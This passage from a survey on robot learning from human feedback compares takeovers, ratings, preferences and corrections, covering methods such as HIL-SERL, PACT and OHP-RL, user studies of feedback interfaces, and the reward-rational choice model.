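The simplest way to use a takeover is to train the policy to imitate it. DAgger, a method from 2011, collects human corrections in the situations the policy gets into, which demonstrations may not cover, and adds them to the training data. In a later version, HG-DAgger, the person decides when to take over. But a policy that copies people also copies their hesitations, and nothing in its training favours a faster way of doing the task.

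*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system that combines takeovers with trial and error. For each task, an operator first steers the robot through examples of success and failure, which usually takes about five minutes. A classifier trained on these examples then gives the robot a reward of 1 when it recognises a finished task and 0 otherwise. The operator also records 20 to 30 demonstrations. The robot then practises, and the operator can take over at any moment with a SpaceMouse, a hand controller that moves in three dimensions.

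The system stores the robot's experience in an *RL buffer* and the demonstrations in a *demo buffer*, and it stores takeover steps in both. Each training batch draws half its examples from each buffer, so the learner sees each takeover step more often than each of the robot's own steps. If the RL buffer holds 1,000 steps and the demo buffer 400, it sees a takeover step 3.5 times as often as one of the robot's own.

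The learner is an off-policy actor-critic algorithm, with a critic that estimates $Q(s,a)$, the expected return of each action. For each stored step, which led to a reward $r$ and a next state $s'$, the algorithm moves $Q(s,a)$ towards the target

$$y = r + \gamma\, Q(s', a')$$

where $a'$ is the action the current policy would choose in $s'$. The policy then shifts towards actions to which the critic gives high values, with a bonus for staying somewhat random. This update doesn't tell the policy to copy the human. A human action becomes more likely only if the critic rates it above the alternatives. Because the discount factor γ is below 1, a quick success is worth more than a slow one, and the robot can become faster than its teacher.

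Because the classifier defines the goal in HIL-SERL, a takeover only helps the robot find a way to reach it, whereas a push in Losey and colleagues' system changes the goal itself.

### Memory cards, shelves and a timing belt

Luo and colleagues trained policies for 12 tasks, and each policy succeeded in all 100 of its test attempts. Training took between 1 and 2.5 hours for every task except the timing belt, in which two arms have to thread a flexible belt over pulleys while adjusting the tension. That took six hours. Six of the tasks were:

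| Task | Training (hours) | Success with HG-DAgger | Success with HIL-SERL | Seconds per attempt, HG-DAgger | Seconds per attempt, HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a memory card | 1.5 | 29% | 100% | 8.3 | 4.8 |
| Clip a USB cable in place | 1.25 | 95% | 100% | 7.2 | 4.2 |
| Fit the top of an IKEA shelf | 1 | 35% | 100% | 8.9 | 2.4 |
| Fit a car dashboard part | 2 | 41% | 100% | 20.3 | 8.8 |
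| Pass an object between arms | 2.5 | 79% | 100% | 16.1 | 13.6 |
| Install a timing belt | 6 | 2% | 100% | 9.1 | 7.2 |

HG-DAgger had the same number of practice attempts and about as many takeovers, so the comparison isolates how the algorithm uses the feedback. Luo and colleagues ran it on ten tasks, where it succeeded 54% of the time. The other two tasks, flipping an object in a pan and knocking a block out of a Jenga tower with a whip, involve movements too fast for takeovers to be practical. The Jenga policy learned from 30 demonstrations and its own practice.

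Luo and colleagues also removed the takeovers from three tasks and provided 200 demonstrations to make up for them. Success fell from 100% to 48% for the memory card and to 0% for the dashboard, but stayed at 100% for the pan. Takeovers therefore seem to matter most when the robot has to keep adjusting to what it sees and touches. Without demonstrations or takeovers, the robot learned none of the three.

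When the experimenters forced the gripper open during the dashboard task, the robot grasped the part again and carried on. Luo and colleagues attribute this recovery to the robot's own exploration, which imitation lacks. But they trained a separate policy from scratch for each task, and did not test the method in unstructured environments or with widely varied starting conditions.

They also found that the policy improved faster when the operator made specific corrections and otherwise let the robot explore. They advise against frequent long takeovers that end in success, especially early in training, because these make the critic overestimate how well the policy is doing.

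### Takeovers in a large pretrained policy

The robotics company Physical Intelligence used takeovers to improve a policy that could already do many tasks. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a *vision-language-action model*, a large network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs motor commands. The model folds laundry, assembles cardboard boxes and makes espresso.

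After each batch of attempts, people label every attempt as a success or a failure. A second network, the value function, learns to predict how many steps remain until success, with a large penalty for failure. The system uses these predictions to estimate each action's advantage, meaning how much better the next few steps went than expected. It labels the action "Advantage: positive" if the estimate exceeds a threshold and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. The policy trains on all the attempts with the label as part of its input, and at run time it always receives the positive label. Torne and colleagues' preference system similarly writes scores into the policy's instructions.

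Takeovers are an exception, since they always get the positive label, whatever the value function predicts. Amin and colleagues call this reasonable if human experts always give good corrections. But they also write that a takeover is disruptive, that even experts can't guarantee consistent quality, and that takeovers can't improve subtle things such as overall speed. They use takeovers to fix large mistakes and to show the robot solutions it would not find by itself, and leave the details to the robot's own practice. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) adapts the recipe to a humanoid for shops and also labels every correction positive.

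For box assembly, each of two rounds used 600 attempts by the robot alone and 360 with takeovers. The robot finished fewer boxes per hour after the first round, but twice as many as it had originally after the second. On the varied-laundry and espresso tasks, the full method more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate.

It is hard to say how much of this came from the takeovers, because the main experiments don't compare the same task with and without them. Amin and colleagues left takeovers out when the robot learned to fold T-shirts and shorts, and two rounds of 300 attempts still increased its output by 50%. In another test without takeovers, the robot learned to fold a shirt with the collar facing up and succeeded 97% of the time. A pretrained policy already succeeds fairly often, so it can learn from its own good attempts. HIL-SERL starts with a policy that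 almost never succeeds, which may be why takeovers made so much difference there.

### Who gets the credit for a rescue?

Suppose the arm tips the cup, the teacher takes over and straightens it, and ten steps after the mistake the cup is on the shelf. With a discount factor of 0.98, a reward of 1 ten steps later is worth 0.82. If that value propagates back to the step where the arm tipped the cup, the critic learns to assign a high value to tipping it.

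In principle, the target in HIL-SERL should prevent this, because it uses the action the policy would choose at the moment of the takeover rather than the human's. But the robot never carried out that action, so the critic was trained only on the human's action in that state and may give similar values to other actions.

*Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tries to correct this overestimate with a method called PACT. It first looks for the steps that went wrong. A small network learns from 20 demonstrations to estimate how much of the task is done. If its estimate drops by more than 0.045 within four steps before a takeover, PACT marks the start of a bad segment. The segment ends when the estimate begins to rise for three steps in a row, or just before the takeover.

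PACT then treats the human's first action in the takeover as preferred to the policy's own action in the same state. If the critic disagrees and gives the policy's action a higher value, the difference

$$A = \max\big(Q(s, a_{\text{policy}}) - Q(s, a_{\text{human}}),\ 0\big)$$

is used to lower the critic's targets in the bad segment. The last step loses the full amount and earlier steps lose less, down to 5% of it at the start of the segment. If the critic gives the policy's action 0.7 and the human's 0.5, the target falls by 0.2 for the last step, 0.045 for one in the middle and 0.01 for the first. If the critic already prefers the human's action, nothing changes. A separate term in the policy's training pulls its actions towards the human's choice and away from the one the human overrode.

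Liu and colleagues compared PACT with HIL-SERL on five tasks with a six-joint arm:

| Task | Success, HIL-SERL | Success, PACT | Steps under human control, HIL-SERL | Steps under human control, PACT | Training minutes, HIL-SERL | Training minutes, PACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press a toaster handle | 85% | 95% | 44% | 19% | 23 | 21 |
| Insert a block | 73% | 90% | 45% | 33% | 52 | 30 |
| Pick up a toy banana | 67% | 95% | 36% | 26% | 75 | 47 |
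| Put an eggplant on a plate | 55% | 70% | 55% | 37% | 111 | 95 |
| Move a part between pegs | 10% | 62.5% | 56% | 47% | 143 | 122 |
| Average | 58% | 82.5% | 47% | 32% | 81 | 63 |

The average improvement of 24.5 percentage points falls to 17.5 without the peg task. Training was 1.3 times faster on average. HIL-SERL did much worse here than in Luo and colleagues' experiments, where it always reached 100% and the operator eventually stopped taking over. The two studies used different tasks, robots and training times, so both results could be right, but the gap shows that HIL-SERL's perfect scores don't necessarily carry over to other setups.

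After 30 minutes of training, PACT succeeded 90% of the time on the block task. The success rate was 60% without the critic correction and 80% without the pull towards the human's action.

### Were the steps before the takeover bad?

PACT counts a step before a takeover as a mistake only if progress seemed to fall there. Liu and colleagues compared the segments marked this way with normal ones. On all five tasks, the arm took a less direct route in the marked segments, though the difference was tiny for the toaster (0.521 against 0.530, where 1 is a straight line). Its direction also differed more from the nearest demonstration, by 64° to 83° compared with 39° to 55°. This second comparison isn't fully independent, because the network that marks the segments learned from the same demonstrations. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the network can go wrong in tasks where the robot has to repeat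 a movement or go backwards for a while. For example, an arm that lifts a part off one peg to put it on another may look as if it is undoing its work.

They also compared the critic's values in the marked segments with the returns the robot received. HIL-SERL's critic overestimated the returns on all five tasks, by 0.02 to 0.11. PACT's underestimated them on all five, by 0.04 to 0.15, and its error was larger than HIL-SERL's on four. But the returns include the human's help, because they came from attempts that succeeded after a person stepped in. The policy would presumably have done worse alone, in which case the right value for its actions is below the measured return. So although PACT appears to overcorrect, its values may be more accurate than these errors suggest. The comparison doesn't show how low the values should be.

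### When the teacher and the critic disagree

A takeover can also convey something the reward leaves out. In *OHP-RL*, Mo, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a Franka arm to press a bell. The reward depends only on whether the bell has been pressed, so a robot moving quickly may come in from the side and risk tipping it over. The operator takes over to bring the arm back above the bell, which Mo and colleagues interpret as a preference for a safer approach.

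For every takeover step, OHP-RL stores the human's action $a_p$ and the policy's rejected action $a_w$. It adds a term to the policy's training that makes the current action $a$ more like the first and less like the second:

$$g(s)\,\big(\lVert a - a_p \rVert - \lVert a - a_w \rVert\big)$$

The algorithm minimises this term alongside the usual objective of finishing the task. The *gate* $g(s)$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the preference counts in each state. In states where a human took over, it learns to match

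$$\frac{1}{1 + \exp\!\big(Q(s, a) - Q(s, a_p)\big)}$$

so the preference counts for more when the critic values the human's action above the policy's current one. In states the robot handled alone, training pushes the gate towards zero. As the policy catches up with the teacher, the gate falls to about 0.5. It doesn't close completely: if the two values differ by at most 1, the target stays between 0.27 and 0.73.

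When the critic rates the policy's action above the human's, PACT treats the critic as wrong and lowers its values, while OHP-RL gives the human's action less weight. Trusting the human makes sense early in training, when the critic has been trained on little data. Later, the policy may have found a better action than the human's usual one, and then OHP-RL's approach has the advantage. The two projects used different tasks, and neither tested the other's method.

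OHP-RL's final success rates, without human help, were:

| Method | Press a bell | Push a ball | Move a sandbag |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 64% | 26% | 12% |
| HIL-SERL | 98% | 36% | 16% |
| SILRI | 100% | 46% | 66% |
| OHP-RL | 100% | 70% | 68% |

SILRI trains a second network to imitate the operator's takeovers and keeps the policy close to it. On the sandbag task, it practically tied with OHP-RL. When the operator gave cruder corrections, which only moved the arm to a safe region instead of towards a good path, SILRI fell to 30% and OHP-RL to 52%. A system that copies the operator suffers more when the operator's actions are safe but don't advance the task.

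Mo and colleagues also tested whether preferences alone were enough. Without the reinforcement learning objective for the policy, success on the bell task fell from 100% to 34%. With the gate fixed at 0.5 in every state, success was 76%. The learned gate had an average value close to 0.5, so its variation between states matters.

### What the timing says about the teacher

The systems so far mostly learn from what the teacher did after taking over. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, examined what can also be learned from when the teacher takes over. They used 876 corrections from 120 people who had supervised a seven-joint arm as it picked up and placed objects.

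Wang and Fitzgerald turned each correction into two kinds of comparison. The first uses *how* the person corrected the robot, and ranks each point on the corrected path above the corresponding point on the robot's planned path. The second uses *when* the person took over, and ranks each state before the takeover above the state that followed it, as if the robot had been getting steadily worse. A network learned a value function from these pairs, much as a reward model learns from pairs of video clips. They then tested whether the values could help locate the person's goal on the table and predict how many seconds remained until the correction.

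The "how" pairs were better for finding the goal, with an error of 0.07 compared with 0.16 for the "when" pairs, measured as the divergence between the predicted and correct distributions over locations. The "when" pairs were better for predicting the correction, with an average error of 0.94 seconds compared with 1.18 for the "how" pairs. These figures come from the tests used to choose the models' settings, and the final comparison gave the same order. Combining both kinds did well on both tasks but did not significantly beat the better kind on either.

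The baseline was a version of *MILE* (2025), Korkmaz and Bıyık's method, which also learns from both the timing and the content of takeovers. The combined model did significantly better on both tasks (p < 0.001). But MILE learns policies, and Wang and Fitzgerald had to rebuild it to learn values, so the comparison isn't a direct test of the original.

The results partly support the idea that things were going wrong before the takeover. Assuming a steady decline worked better than assuming that the robot first improves and then gets worse. But comparing each state only with the next worked better than comparing all pairs of earlier and later states. A takeover therefore seems to indicate the direction in which things were moving more than whether any particular step was bad. People can also step in when the robot would have succeeded anyway.

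### Does silence mean approval?

A learner that treats a takeover as a sign of disapproval might treat every step without one as approved. Luo and colleagues advise operators to let the robot explore its own mistakes, so an operator who follows that advice would mislead such a learner. HIL-SERL avoids the problem by judging steps without takeovers by their outcome, and OHP-RL doesn't apply its preference term to those steps.

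MILE takes a position in between. As Wang and Fitzgerald describe it, the teacher compares what they would do with what they expect the robot to do, and becomes likely to intervene when the difference in value exceeds a threshold $c$. In their version, the probability is

$$P(\text{takeover}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\text{expected gain} - c}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ allows for inconsistency. In the cup example, changing path A into B gains 0.5. With σ = 0.25, a strict teacher whose threshold is 0.25 interrupts A 84% of the time, but a patient one whose threshold is 0.75 does so only 16% of the time.

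Silence from the strict teacher is also good evidence that the path is fine, because that teacher is 5.3 times as likely to stay silent when the robot takes B as when it takes A. Silence from the patient teacher is much weaker evidence, because the ratio is only 1.2. If the robot assumes that every teacher is strict, it will mistake the patient teacher's tolerance for approval.

Wang and Fitzgerald's models mostly worked about as well on people whose corrections were not in the training data, which suggests that teachers have a good deal in common. But this result is an average and doesn't measure any individual's threshold. Every path in their data ended in a correction, so the models learned to predict when a person would step in, not whether they would. No one trained a robot on the learned values.

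### What the teacher has to put in

Takeovers require somebody to watch the robot the whole time and react in time to prevent a failure, whereas a person who compares video clips can take a break between questions. On the peg task, PACT needed a human at the controls for 47% of the robot's steps in a session of about two hours, and the robot still failed more than a third of its tests. In many tasks, people also have to reset the scene between attempts, and in Amin and colleagues' system they label the outcomes too.

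Takeovers require more skill than rating or choosing, because the teacher has to steer the arm with a hand controller, starting from whatever awkward position the robot has reached. Amin and colleagues used expert teleoperators and still found the quality uneven. OHP-RL's results with cruder corrections suggest that a better algorithm can make up for some of this, but OHP-RL still did 16 percentage points worse with them.

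## Experiments that put the interfaces side by side

Taking over a robot is more work for a teacher than picking the better of two clips. It is hard to tell from separate projects whether the robot learns enough to justify the extra work, because each project has its own robot, task and algorithm. A fairer test gives people different interfaces for the same task. Hindemith, Bruns and colleagues (2022) did this with a physical robot in *Interactive Robot Task Learning*. Some people rated single attempts with stars, and others chose the better of two attempts.

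### Cup and ball

Pepper, a humanoid robot 1.2 metres tall, had a cup attached to its hand and a ball hanging from the cup on a string. It had to swing the ball up and catch it in the cup. An experimenter recorded one movement by guiding the robot's arm, with the ball missing the cup, and every session started from this recording. The 30 participants, 15 per interface, had little experience with robots.

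A short formula describes the movement of the arm's five joints:

$$x_t = x_0 + W\,h(t)$$

Here $x_0$ contains the starting joint angles, $h(t)$ consists of ten smooth curves that peak one after another, and $W$ sets how much each curve moves each joint. Feedback changes only the 50 numbers in $W$.

In the star group, the robot performed ten random variations of its current movement, and the teacher gave each one to five stars. The algorithm then replaced the current movement with an average of the ten versions of $W$, giving more weight to those with more stars. In the choice group, the algorithm drew one random change $\epsilon$, and the robot performed $W + \epsilon$ and $W - \epsilon$. The version the teacher preferred became the new movement. Neither algorithm builds a reward model, so Pepper could not practise alone between answers as Christiano and colleagues' agents did.

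A session ended after five catches in a row or 80 attempts, which allowed up to 80 ratings but only 40 choices. The choices still worked better. Robots in the choice group first caught the ball after 19 attempts on average, compared with 36 in the star group (p < 0.01). They caught it in 30% of their attempts, compared with 18% (p < 0.05). Twelve of the 15 made five catches in a row, compared with seven in the star group. Sessions took six to seven minutes on average, with no significant difference between the groups.

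Hindemith and colleagues expected people to have a better experience with choices, but their questionnaires showed no significant difference in ratings of enjoyment, usability, workload, the robot's success or people's impression of the robot. The star group even rated the robot's success slightly higher (4.2 against 3.7 out of 5, p = 0.14). However, each participant used only one interface and had nothing to compare it with, and groups of 15 can reveal only large differences.

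### Did the people or the algorithms make the difference?

The two groups also used different algorithms, one of which updated the movement after every pair and the other after every ten attempts. Hindemith and colleagues made both reduce their random variations at the same rate per attempt, but the choice algorithm might still have been better at this task regardless of who gave the feedback.

They therefore replaced the teachers with two cameras, which measured how far the ball was from the cup as it fell past the rim. The star algorithm received the distances themselves, and the choice algorithm received only the information about which attempt came closer. Each algorithm ran 30 times:

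| Source of feedback | Attempts until first catch, star algorithm | Attempts until first catch, choice algorithm | Share of catches, star algorithm | Share of catches, choice algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 36.0 | 18.9 | 18% | 30% |
| Cameras | 24.1 | 27.9 | 25% | 19% |

With the cameras, the star algorithm had a higher share of catches (p < 0.05), but the difference in first catches was not significant. The choice algorithm is therefore not always better, and Hindemith and colleagues attribute the original result to people being better at choosing than at rating.

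The follow-up doesn't fully support this, because replacing people with cameras also changed the scale from whole stars to exact distances. The star algorithm may have done worse because of the coarse scale as well as the teachers' inconsistency, and rounding the distances to five levels would have shown how much each mattered. Bad star ratings also can't explain why people did better than the cameras when choosing. People may have benefited from watching the whole swing, since a few said they had considered its momentum.

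### When a near miss stops earning five stars

In interviews after the session, ten of the star raters said they had at first given high ratings when the ball came close to the rim, but after the first catch gave them only for catches. However, the paper's frequency table lists only six people who changed their strategy. Nobody in the choice group reported a change, and most of them judged by the distance to the cup throughout.

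This resembles the dog-training experiment behind COACH, in which people praised the same step less if their dog had already done better. Nobody told Pepper's teachers how good the robot had been, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on teachers being told.

Hindemith and colleagues name three known problems with rating scales. People use the same scale differently, their early experience largely determines how they use it (*anchoring*), and their standards change over time (*drift*). Suppose a teacher gives a near miss five stars on attempt 3, and the robot makes its first catch on attempt 7. The catch can't get more than five stars, so the algorithm weights both movements equally. If a similar near miss then gets three stars on attempt 9, the algorithm treats two nearly identical movements as different in quality. Pepper's algorithm averages only within a batch of ten, so a change in standards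 between batches does less harm. A reward model trained on a whole session's ratings would mix the old standard with the new one.

Ten people in the group that chose between two movements thought they had made mistakes, about as many as in the star group, mostly because the movements were too similar or hard to judge. Choosing became harder as training went on, because the algorithm made smaller random changes, which produced more similar pairs.

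Two participants who rated with stars said they gave extra stars to motivate the robot. Another rated strictly to make it change its movement and was disappointed when nothing happened. Participants didn't know that the algorithm needed all ten ratings before it could respond. Part of the advantage of choices may therefore be that Pepper responded to them immediately. A rating system could be designed to do the same.

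### Two grades instead of five

*Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reported a result more favourable to ratings. Twenty novices taught one of three simulated robots, using each interface for 30 minutes in random order. They gave preferences by comparing two clips of one to two seconds each, and ratings by calling a single clip of that length good or bad.

Both kinds of feedback trained a reward model, using the network and settings from Christiano and colleagues' system. For ratings, the algorithm rescales the model's predicted returns so that the worst rated clip has $\tilde R = 0$ and the best has $\tilde R = 1$. If grade $i$ covers the range from $b_i$ to $b_{i+1}$, the probability that the teacher gives this grade is

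$$P(i) \propto \exp\!\big(-k\,(\tilde R - b_i)(\tilde R - b_{i+1})\big)$$

where a higher $k$ means a more consistent teacher. The product in the brackets is negative inside the range and positive outside it, so the most likely grade is the one whose range contains the clip. If the boundary between bad and good is at 0.7 and $k$ is 30, a clip at 0.8 has a 95% chance of being called good, while one exactly on the boundary has a 50% chance.

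The algorithm places the boundaries so that each range of predictions contains as many clips as the teacher put in that grade. If a strict teacher calls 30 out of 100 clips good, the boundary lies just below the 30 highest predictions. This corrects for differences in strictness between teachers, but not for a teacher who becomes stricter halfway through. White and colleagues list inconsistency over time as an open problem.

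Participants gave 14 ratings or 8.7 preferences per minute. Because ratings had only two grades, a rating and a preference each provided at most one bit, so ratings could provide more information in the same time. Participants found giving preferences more demanding and more discouraging, but they liked the two interfaces equally. One participant liked giving preferences more because it was more challenging.

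The robots learned about as well from ratings as from preferences, or better. White and colleagues also report a consistent advantage for ratings among the three most successful novices on each of two tasks. That selection leaves out the sessions that went badly, including a ratings session that ended far below the rest, and beginners can't know in advance whether they will be among the most successful.

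These findings contradict the Pepper experiment less directly than they may seem to. Judging something good or bad is easier than giving it one to five stars, and watching another clip takes only a second or two. White and colleagues gave both interfaces equal time, whereas Hindemith and colleagues limited the number of attempts. The result also qualifies Christiano and colleagues' finding that simulated robots learned much less well from exact scores than from comparisons. Their network had to predict the size of each score, whereas White and colleagues' network only had to put each clip in the right grade.

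More grades can let people express finer distinctions, but people don't use them evenly. When one of the researchers tried two to eight grades on a simulated robot, three to seven worked better than two or eight. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people rated recorded movements, and some used certain grades only once. They also often gave different ratings to movements that earned similar rewards from the benchmark, which could reflect inconsistency or preferences that the benchmark doesn't measure. Participants generally didn't find the rating difficult.

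### Which questions tire people?

Koppol, Admoni and Simmons (2021), in *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, measured the effort of answering, without training anything on the answers. They recruited 144 people online and gave half of them a lunar lander task and the other half an image captioning task. Each person tried four kinds of interaction, with five questions for each:

- In *showing*, they piloted the lander with the keyboard or typed a caption.
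- In *categorizing*, they gave a landing or a caption a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.
- In *sorting*, they chose the better of two landings or captions.
- In *evaluating*, they used a slider to select the best part of a landing, or a grid to select the parts of the image that best justified a caption.

Meanwhile, they had to press a key whenever a circle on the screen turned pink. A slow reaction suggests that the main task is using up attention. Participants also reported their mental effort and answered questions about confidence, frustration and usability. The table lists the statistically significant differences, and the last row gives the overall order of preference:

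| Measure | Lunar lander | Image captions |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction to the circle | Slower in showing than in categorizing | Fastest in evaluating |
| Reported mental effort | Highest in evaluating; higher in sorting than in categorizing | Highest in evaluating |
| Time per answer | Longest in evaluating; longer in sorting than in showing or categorizing | Longest in evaluating |
| Confidence in each answer | Higher in showing and categorizing than in sorting and evaluating | Highest in showing; higher in categorizing than in sorting and evaluating |
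| Frustration | Highest in evaluating | Highest in evaluating |
| Unnecessary complexity | Highest in evaluating | Highest in evaluating; higher in sorting than in categorizing |
| Ease of use | Lowest in evaluating | Lowest in evaluating |
| Confidence in using the interface | Lowest in evaluating | Lowest in evaluating; higher in showing than in sorting |
| Order of preference | Showing, sorting, categorizing, evaluating | Categorizing, sorting, showing, evaluating |

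The two measures of effort give conflicting results for captions, where people reacted fastest during the interaction they found hardest. Koppol and colleagues suggest that participants spent longer on those questions and so had more chances to respond to the circle. People don't always prefer the interaction that takes less effort. Participants in the lander task ranked choosing between two landings above giving a thumbs up or down, although it took longer, required more mental effort and left them less sure of their answers.

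The word "evaluating" can mislead here because other researchers use it for praise and blame. In this experiment, scalar feedback was the thumbs-up or thumbs-down, one of the easiest interactions. Koppol and colleagues' classification also puts corrections under evaluating, because a person can correct a movement at any point. But for the evaluating task, their participants marked the best part of each landing instead of correcting it, even though half the landings failed. Someone who sees a cup tilting may find it much easier to straighten it than to decide which three seconds of the movement were best.

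Koppol and colleagues had expected interactions with more possible answers to be harder. But demonstrating a landing was among the easiest, even though pressing one of four keys at every moment allows vastly more answers than giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They suggest that people don't consider all the possibilities. The same could be true of pushing a robot's arm, though pressing a lander's keys is a poor guide to the effort of moving seven joints.

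### People change their feedback when the robot fails

In the experiments above, researchers told people how to respond. Huang, Sheidlower and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effect of Robot Errors on Human Teaching Dynamics*, let 32 people choose between rating a robot's movement as good or bad and instructing it with a single action, such as "move to left" or "close gripper". Another 30 people typed their feedback. Everyone saw the same six videos, each about 20 seconds long, of a robot arm preparing a salad. In two videos, the arm added the right ingredient. In the others, it poured from an empty cup, failed to grasp the tomatoes, dropped onions outside the bowl, or added dishwasher pods.

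Participants in both groups also marked which part of the video their feedback referred to, and they marked shorter parts when the robot made an error. People with a choice tended to rate successful attempts and give instructions after errors (p < 0.001), and those who typed wrote more about errors. People with a choice also spent longer on errors (p < 0.001), perhaps because an instruction takes longer to choose than "good" or "bad", and their time rose slightly when they considered the error more severe. Those who typed didn't spend significantly longer on errors.

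The dishwasher pods were an exception. Participants considered this error the worst, but used good-or-bad ratings for it more often than for the others. One explained that "it is not about movements, more like not knowing a concept". Learning from movements has the same problem when the reward model lacks a feature, because steering the gripper to another cup doesn't show the robot that the pods are inedible.

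If teachers choose the interface, they rate the robot's successful attempts and give instructions about the failed ones. Comparing what the robot learned from ratings with what it learned from instructions would then also compare good attempts with bad ones.

The people who typed rated their interface as more expressive than the others rated theirs (p = 0.011), with no significant difference in ease of use. But many who typed only pointed out the error, such as the robot missing the bowl, without explaining what to do instead. A few encouraged the robot after it had failed to pick up the tomatoes, which a learning algorithm could wrongly count as approval. Huang and colleagues used recorded videos, so they couldn't observe how teaching changes when the robot responds to it.

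### Words against comparisons and sliders

More recent experiments have mostly compared language with other kinds of feedback. Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026), in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, asked ten adults with partial or complete paralysis how a robot should behave while fetching things in a kitchen. The participants watched videos and expressed their preferences in three ways, in varying order. Selecting settings such as the robot's speed on a questionnaire took just over four minutes on average, and describing their reactions in their own words took just over six. The third method, comparing pairs of settings, would have required 153 answers. The researchers stopped participants after 30 minutes, when they had completed about 41.

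That is about 44 seconds per comparison, whereas White and colleagues' participants needed seven. The workload was also much higher than with language. But the system went through the pairs exhaustively instead of selecting the most informative ones, so the result is weak evidence of how tiring active preference learning would be. The questionnaire wasn't scalar feedback, because people specified the behaviour they wanted instead of scoring what the robot had done. Shankar and colleagues didn't compare the resulting behaviour, because the unfinished comparisons left no complete model to test.

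Language was also easier in *PrioriTouch* (2025), in which a robot's arm touched people sitting in a wheelchair or lying on a bed. Ten of the 11 participants preferred describing the contact to setting its magnitude with controls, and they reported less mental demand and irritation when describing it. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, people taught an arm better with typed comments than with randomly chosen comparisons. Together, the two studies make a reasonable case for using language when people can say what is wrong.

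Other experiments keep the kind of feedback the same and change how people give it. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), ten experts spent 21 minutes comparing pairs of movements and 21 minutes using an interface for comparing groups. The group interface led to 61% more reward on average, but the sample was too small to establish a difference. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares binary ratings that the system requests with ratings that people offer unprompted.

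### The missing test of corrections

Of the three main kinds of feedback, only scores and preferences are compared directly in these experiments using both novice teachers and robots that learned from their answers. The evidence comparing scores with corrections comes only from instructions and advice. Huang and colleagues' participants named an action, but no robot carried it out. In *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2020), people either judged what an agent had done or advised it on what to do. Those who gave advice on what to do considered their input more accurate and thought the agent followed it better. These findings are the teachers' impressions, and giving advice is physically much easier than holding a robot's arm.

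The only evidence comparing preferences with corrections comes from the five people who taught a Baxter robot at the checkout, and they switched freely between ranked lists and hand edits. None of these experiments assigned some people to push or take over a robot and others to score or compare its movements in the same task. The 120 people in Wang and Fitzgerald's study gave only corrections. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, the robot asked for demonstrations in three ways, and the eight participants in *How Should We Teach Robots?* gave demonstrations with different devices.

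Anyone running such an experiment would also have to decide what counts as an equal amount of teaching. A rating requires one attempt and a preference requires two, but a push happens during an attempt the robot is already making. If the number of attempts were fixed, one person could correct the arm with several pushes while another gives a single rating. If teaching time were fixed instead, a person comparing recorded clips could get through dozens while the arm completes one movement.

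## One model for all three kinds of feedback, and what combining them gains

We can compare the interfaces on paper even without such an experiment, if a single formula covers them all. In 2020, Jeon and colleagues proposed one that treats every piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options, even if nobody listed the options for the teacher. They call this a *reward-rational choice*.

### Every answer as a choice

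To interpret a piece of feedback, the robot needs to know which options the teacher had and which trajectory each option stands for. Jeon and colleagues call the link from an option $c$ to a trajectory its *grounding*, written ψ. The noisy choice model then gives the probability of each option in the set $C$:

$$P(c) = \frac{\exp(\beta R(\psi(c)))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\beta R(\psi(c')))}$$

The kinds of feedback differ only in $C$ and ψ:

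| Feedback | Options | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | The two paths on the screen | The path itself |
| Edited path | The edited path and the robot's own | The path itself |
| Push | Every push the teacher could have given | The robot's path, bent by that push |
| Score | Reward or punishment | For reward, the path the robot took; for punishment, the path the teacher expected |
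| Off switch | Press it or do nothing | The robot stays where it is, or carries on as planned |

A teacher who pushes the robot can choose from far more options than the robot could show on a screen. But the robot has to assume what those options were, and Jeon and colleagues warn that it may get them wrong.

Suppose the arm is carrying the cup along path A and the teacher pushes it onto B. If the robot treats this as an edit, the only options are A and B, and at β = 1 the teacher picks B with probability 0.62. If the robot assumes that the teacher could also have pushed the arm onto C, that probability falls to 0.49. With C among the options, the robot also learns that the teacher passed up a path with a lot of tilt, which favours the true weights (−1, −2) over (−1, 0). This inference is unjustified if the teacher never realised that the arm could take path C.

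To combine several pieces of feedback, the robot multiplies their probabilities, and each kind of feedback can have its own β. This assumes that the pieces are independent once the reward is fixed. That assumption can fail, because a teacher who misjudges the tilt from where they are standing may make the same mistake in a rating and in a push.

Jeon and colleagues also point out that a robot can learn from which type of feedback a person chooses to give. Someone who switches the arm off when they could have corrected it presumably thought stopping was the better response. Huang and colleagues' participants do seem to choose systematically, tending to rate the robot's successes and give instructions after its errors.

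### Where scores don't fit

A score is the hardest of the three kinds of feedback to ground in the robot's movements, because a number doesn't correspond to any particular one. To solve this, Jeon and colleagues follow the finding behind COACH that people judge a learner relative to what they expected of it. But the robot never sees the expected path and has to guess it.

Suppose the arm takes path A and the teacher presses the punishment button. If the teacher expected B, the robot learns nothing about tilt. If the teacher expected C, the press means that C is better than A, which is much more likely if the teacher doesn't care about tilt. At β = 5, this raises the probability of the weights (−1, 0) from 50% to 86%. How much the robot can learn from the press therefore depends on which path the teacher expected, which the robot can't observe.

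Star ratings fit the model less well, because five options would need five trajectories and no trajectory obviously corresponds to "two stars". White and colleagues' rating model avoids this problem by dividing the range of possible returns into grades, but that requires a different formula.

### How many bits an answer can hold

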